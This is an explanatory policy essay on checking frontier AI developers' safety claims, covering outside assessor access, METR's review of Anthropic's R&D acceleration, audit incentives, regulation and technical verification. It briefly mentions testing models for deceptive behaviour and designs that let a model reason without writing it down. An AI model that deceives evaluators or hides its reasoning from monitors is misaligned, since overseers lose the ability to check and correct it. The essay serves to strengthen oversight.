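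It also helps to know whether a test's errors raise or lower scores. If its only error is rejecting some correct answers, a model's real ability is probably at least as good as its score, and a regulator could use the test to show that the model is capable of something dangerous. SWE-bench Verified no longer supports that inference, because its faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, and nobody knows which effect is larger for a given model.

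Rough measures are least useful for ranking two similar models or deciding a case close to a legal limit. A rule-maker could plan for such cases by allowing three verdicts: met, failed and inconclusive. The rule would also have to specify what happens after an inconclusive result, for example that the developer must keep its stricter safeguards until a better test is conclusive. Otherwise a developer could benefit from an evaluation that was too poor to show anything.

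## Having the results checked by outsiders

A developer that designs, runs and scores its own evaluations has a commercial interest in the results. Critics therefore want an outside person or organisation (an assessor) to examine the developer's models or practices. How much an assessor can confirm depends mainly on what the developer lets them see.

### What each degree of access can establish

Anyone with an account can query a released model. Such queries can show that the model leaks an address or helps with a cyberattack, but they are a poor way to learn what it could do without its safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that filters can hide a model's real ability and that limits on use may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Testing this way also finds any danger only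 after release.

Assessors who get the model before release can find dangers in time to affect the decision to release it, and the developer can give them a version that doesn't refuse. But they often have to hurry. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Internal documents let a reviewer check the developer's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument this way, but may miss facts that the developer left out of the documents.

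An assessor who can examine the model's internals can calculate extraction risks directly and check whether deleted facts return after fine-tuning. With access to the training records, they can also look for conversations from users who opted out.

Some questions are about people, such as why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continue after the June alert. To answer these questions, an assessor has to work inside the company, read the messages from those days and interview the staff who sent them.

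Charnock and colleagues describe three access levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the model and includes fine-tuning it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
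|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the three standards the Code mentions (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods). A regulator who adopted this reading could check compliance by asking which kinds of access the evaluators had. Charnock and colleagues treat the length of access separately, from none before release to more than 20 working days.

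Access levels describe what the assessor received. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence others can have in the assessor's conclusion.

- AAL-1 was the peak of practice in January 2026. The assessor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about one system's properties.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
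- AAL-3 leaves fewer of the company's claims untested, but the assessor still can't exclude serious deception.
- AAL-4 means that the assessor can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. An assessor could have white-box access to one model and still provide little assurance about the company, which might be running a more capable model that the assessor hasn't examined. They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change, which is sensible for companies that alter their models and settings every few weeks.

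### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run evaluation organisations, which stand to gain if companies accept the terms.

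Anthropic was the first to act. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its evaluations.

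| Point | What the letter's signatories want | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessors | The company, but it should choose several independent organisations | Anthropic, and only METR has the highest tier of access |
| What they see | What highly privileged employees see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Roughly what the company's risk-assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
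| Whom they may interview | Relevant staff, one to one, with direct access to the board | Staff, whom the company encourages to share information |
| Who can redact | The company, for a limited time and to protect listed interests | The company, in narrowly defined categories that METR can challenge in public |
| What they publish | Findings, evidence, methods and the terms of access | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto |
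| Who pays | Nobody whose payment depends on the findings | Donors, though AI companies provide access and tokens |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the letter's terms. It falls short most clearly on model architecture, which could matter for safety because some designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR's funding also protects it less than the table suggests. A company can't cut METR's fee, but it can end the access METR needs for this kind of work.

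Anthropic's other assessors have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it has far less editorial control than the signatories demand. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies, so Faculty would probably fail the letter's condition that an assessor have no other significant business with the developer. Faculty may still do competent work, but readers of its findings should know about the connection.

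OpenAI announced its arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The signatories wanted several organisations with different expertise, and OpenAI comes closer to that in number than Anthropic does. But four assessors with narrow access could learn less than one who can open any file. NDTV reported in October that both companies chose their own reviewers and had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more flexible.

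Altman's promise gives a fair way to judge OpenAI. OpenAI has matched Anthropic if at least one of the four can see as much as METR sees at Anthropic and can publish without approval.

Choosing several assessors doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in 2025, which gives Goodfire a financial link to OpenAI's closest rival. The stake doesn't give Anthropic control of Goodfire, but the signatories want assessors to disclose such ties. METR now works with both companies, so it can compare their practices, which nobody inside either company can easily do. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that assessors who move between developers may inadvertently carry know-how with them.

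Neither chief executive's promise specified how often the assessors would report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. An outsider could check whether a quarterly deadline was met without having any access. The paper suggests starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

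### Why the companies set limits

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. This slightly overstates the assessors' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

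Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants assessors to investigate open questions as scientists do, and to publish much more evidence, enough for others to reach their own conclusions. She says this would let companies copy each other's safety methods, let scientists who don't profit from speed join the argument, and let readers tell a demanding assessor from a friendly one.

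She is right that nobody can verify a vague claim, but many claims are specific. An assessor can verify that a company monitored every training run in October, or deleted certain records on time, without resolving the scientific questions about loss of control. Her point about judging the assessors applies to both kinds of work, and it is the best argument against accepting a verdict without the reasons behind it.

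### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

In its largest published investigation inside a single company so far, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after about 11 weeks of work. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and agents' spending. It also held about 15 interviews on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones.

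METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Access to unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's main estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, which was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic had made one big jump and then carried on at the old rate. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, a conclusion that required Anthropic's private figures.

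METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the company's August risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

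The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a much firmer impression than the company's own analysts had. No outsider could have known this from the published report, and it is probably the best example of why inside access is useful.

When a figure is so close to a threshold, the threshold's wording also matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

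METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If the overall pace had doubled, the extra speed would be 1.0 times the old rate, of which AI would account for 0.8. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI alone multiplied it by

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67

A threshold of "a doubling of the pace" would have been met, but not one of "a doubling caused by AI". The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the share.

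### What stayed hidden or uncertain

Several ranges surround the headline figure, and they measure different things.

| What the range allows for | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in each model's benchmark score | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it couldn't publish | about 1.3–3 times |

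If the figure were 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's confidence that the true figure is closer to two therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't examine.

The benchmarks also cover tasks that a program can mark easily, so they may exaggerate progress on open-ended research. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this very little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the training run. The METR team wasn't unanimous about the overall conclusion.

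METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether METR's final view was better supported than its earlier ones.

For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could report that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, which is much better than an unmarked omission. They still have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence that was removed.

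Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a good argument if METR's conclusion is right. The redactions also protected Anthropic's lead while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text a rival could have used.

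The open letter wouldn't have prevented these redactions. Its signatories allow a company to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic could plausibly have put most of the removed evidence in that category. Their demand for a time limit on the redaction process might have helped more. The embedded METR team has narrower redaction terms than this study did, and McCandlish says the two projects are separate. The team's first report will therefore be a better test of the new arrangement.

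METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. On the scale used by Charnock and colleagues, it had much of the information included in AL3 but less access to the models than AL1 provides. They designed the scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, where information and model access usually go together. For questions about a company's conduct, a requirement should specify access to records and interviews separately from access to the models.

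To reduce reliance on METR's judgement, a second assessor who works for the public could read the unredacted report, which ran to about 100 pages. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

### Who can insist on a check

METR worked at Anthropic by invitation, but the European Commission's AI Office doesn't need one. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and require access through an interface or to source code. A provider that refuses can be fined on the same scale as one that breaches Article 55.

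In principle, the Office could therefore obtain access comparable to AL3 for experts whom the developer didn't choose. Confidentiality rules would limit what the public learned, but the developer couldn't keep evidence from the regulator just because it was commercially sensitive. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it is less certain how far the Office can investigate experiments with a model that a company never intends to release. The Office also needs people who know what to ask for, which is hard even with expert help from the company, as METR's changing view of the bottlenecks shows.

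California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. An earlier draft would have made independent audits compulsory from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Another California measure, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gives people a way to report misconduct by them. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't require any developer to give auditors access.

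Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. Whether a compulsory audit reveals more than a voluntary one depends on its terms. If the developer picks the auditor, sets the scope and writes the framework used to judge its conduct, the audit may confirm only that the company kept undemanding promises.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has the same problem and no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it voluntarily, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord names no technical standard, so each company can choose what it is audited against. One signatory could keep its pledge by hiring a firm to spend two days reading policies, while another gave a team full access to its offices for a year.

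The Accord may still have done some good. Anthropic cited it alongside Amodei's promise when it announced METR's access, and a public pledge makes it more embarrassing for the other signatories to give no outsiders access. That is a reason to expect some checks, but the Accord doesn't specify what would count as a company breaking it.

### Whether the developer should pay

Critics of audits paid for by developers compare them to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and could switch to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. AI auditors would have a similar reason to please their clients, and their market has only a few very large clients.

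Shopping for a favourable verdict is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a borderline model has a 30% chance of satisfying any one careful auditor. A developer that consults three independent auditors and publishes only the best result has a

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

chance of obtaining a pass. Nobody has to lie, as long as the two unfavourable reviews stay in a drawer.

Supporters of private auditing reply that the payment system can change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before they move to or from a developer, and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They would have an independent body oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on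 the body America created after the Enron scandal to inspect the work of financial auditors, who are still paid by the companies they audit.

Good experimental evidence shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how accurately they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

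The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous. Still, the result undermines both the claim that private auditors must fail and the hope that professional pride will keep them honest when their clients choose and pay them. A levy on developers, with a public body that assigns the auditors, would copy the main features of the Gujarat scheme.

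METR avoids a direct financial conflict of interest by taking no fee, but donations are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every frontier developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four developers, each as a whole company instead of one model at a time. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of public releases. That is a good design for a public audit scheme, which would need many more people than METR has.

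### Technical proofs of a developer's claims

A mathematical proof or a tamper-resistant chip could let the public confirm some claims without trusting the developer or its auditor. Some available methods work much better than others on frontier models.

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights before an assessor tests it, and the assessor could later check that the released version has the same hash. This would show whether the assessor had tested the final model or an earlier checkpoint, but not whether the developer actually uses that file to serve customers. The method works at frontier scale today. A trillion weights stored in two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a machine that reads a gigabyte per second could process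 in about 33 minutes.

To let outsiders check the results, the developer could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that is designed to stop even the machine's owner from altering the program inside. The chip signs a statement of what it is running, and outsiders can check the signature. Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with such a mode since the H100 generation, so large models can run this way. However, these chips were designed mainly to protect a customer from a remote attacker, while here the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and forge such statements. An enclave can therefore support an inspection of the data centre but not adequately replace it.

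A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model gave an answer without revealing the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, one machine could prove 96 passes through the model a day. A developer might use this for a few disputed answers from a small model, but not for the traffic of a popular chatbot. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools will probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. Even a perfect proof would confirm only which model gave the answer, not whether the answer was safe.

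Claims about training are the hardest to prove. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that a developer save its checkpoints and the order of its training data, so that a verifier can rerun parts of the training and see whether the results match. Suppose the verifier divides a run into 1,000 segments, and the developer has secretly used forbidden data in ten of them. If the verifier reruns 50 segments at random, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about

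1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to rerun about 260 segments, or a quarter of the training run. That would be very expensive for a frontier model, and the verifier would also need the secret data and similar hardware. No one appears to have demonstrated a full check of this kind on a frontier model.

A developer can, with little effort, make later checks easier by publishing hashes of its training files and records on the day it creates them. An inspector who obtains those files a year later can tell whether anyone has changed them, but not whether they were complete in the first place.
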